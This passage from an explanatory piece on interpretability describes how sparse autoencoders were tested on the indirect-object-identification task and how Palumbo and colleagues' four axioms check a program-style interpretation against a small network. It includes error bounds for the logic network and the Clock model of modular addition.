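- They replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstruction to see whether the model could still do the task, and removed the reconstruction to see whether it no longer could.
- They changed a couple of SAE features to edit an attribute, and checked whether the model gave the same answer as it would with activations from a prompt where that attribute was really different.
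- They looked for features with a clear meaning, and repeated the edits using features chosen by meaning.

An SAE could have several features for "Mary", each active in a different context, and still do well. The researchers also measured how much of the activation each edit removed, so that an edit couldn't succeed by overwriting everything.

Standard SAEs trained on IOI prompts reconstructed the activations well but worked much worse than the supervised features for editing. Two newer types, gated and top-K SAEs, were competitive with the supervised features. A negative-control SAE, whose feature directions stayed at their random starting values, did much worse.

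SAEs trained on ordinary web text did worse at both reconstruction and editing than SAEs trained on IOI prompts. This matters for unstudied heads because nobody has prompts designed around their roles, so researchers would usually have to rely on SAEs trained on ordinary text.

The published circuit also still influences the test, since Makelov and colleagues took the three attributes from it. One attribute records which name comes first, although the model mainly tracks which side of "and" the repeated name is on. In a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store", the two are equivalent, so the test doesn't score an SAE higher for finding the more accurate feature. The researchers acknowledge that choosing the attributes is a central limitation.

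Palumbo and colleagues instead test an interpretation directly against the model. They divide the network into steps and write the interpretation as a program with the same number of steps. One function translates the network's activations into the program's terms, such as a list of clauses, and another translates those terms back into activations. The interpretation then has to meet four conditions, which they call axioms, on nearly all inputs:

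1. After each step, the program's result matches the translated activations.
2. Each step of the program also gives the right result when it starts from the network's own activations.
3. Replacing all the network's steps up to any point with the program's leaves the final answer unchanged.
4. Replacing any single step leaves the final answer unchanged.

Testing each step separately isn't enough, because small errors can accumulate. If ten steps are each wrong on 5% of inputs, the whole program could be wrong on as many as half.

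For the first layer of their logic network, the program's list of clauses was correct for all 80,000 test formulas. The calculation that gave the 65% bound for seven heads gives an upper bound of about 0.004% on the error rate here. This test has far more cases, and the researchers sampled them at random, which nobody has done with known heads.

In the second layer, 34 neurons seem to test different assignments of true and false to the variables. Palumbo and colleagues tried two interpretations. In the simpler one, each neuron is active if any of a certain set of assignments makes the formula true. The other uses decision trees, which allow more complicated rules.

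| Interpretation | Neuron states wrong, at most | Final answers changed, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Any of a set of assignments | 30.9% | 0.3% |
| Decision trees | 18.2% | 1.3% |

The decision trees describe the neurons better, but the simpler interpretation preserves more of the final answers. If we compared the two only on final answers, we would favour the less accurate account of the neurons.

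The axioms can also be too lenient or too strict, depending on how the researchers compare continuous values. They tested the Clock account of modular addition on an existing network, and it matched perfectly when they treated internal states as equal if they led to the same output. When they instead rounded one step's values to one decimal place, the error bound rose to 100%.

Palumbo and colleagues say their four conditions are necessary but may not be sufficient, and they have applied the conditions only to transformers with one or two layers, where they could write a program for the whole model. For a single unstudied head in GPT-2 small, researchers could still test whether a description predicts the head's output and whether replacing that output with the prediction changes the model's answers. They would need to run both tests on each head, including the ones that are hard to describe.
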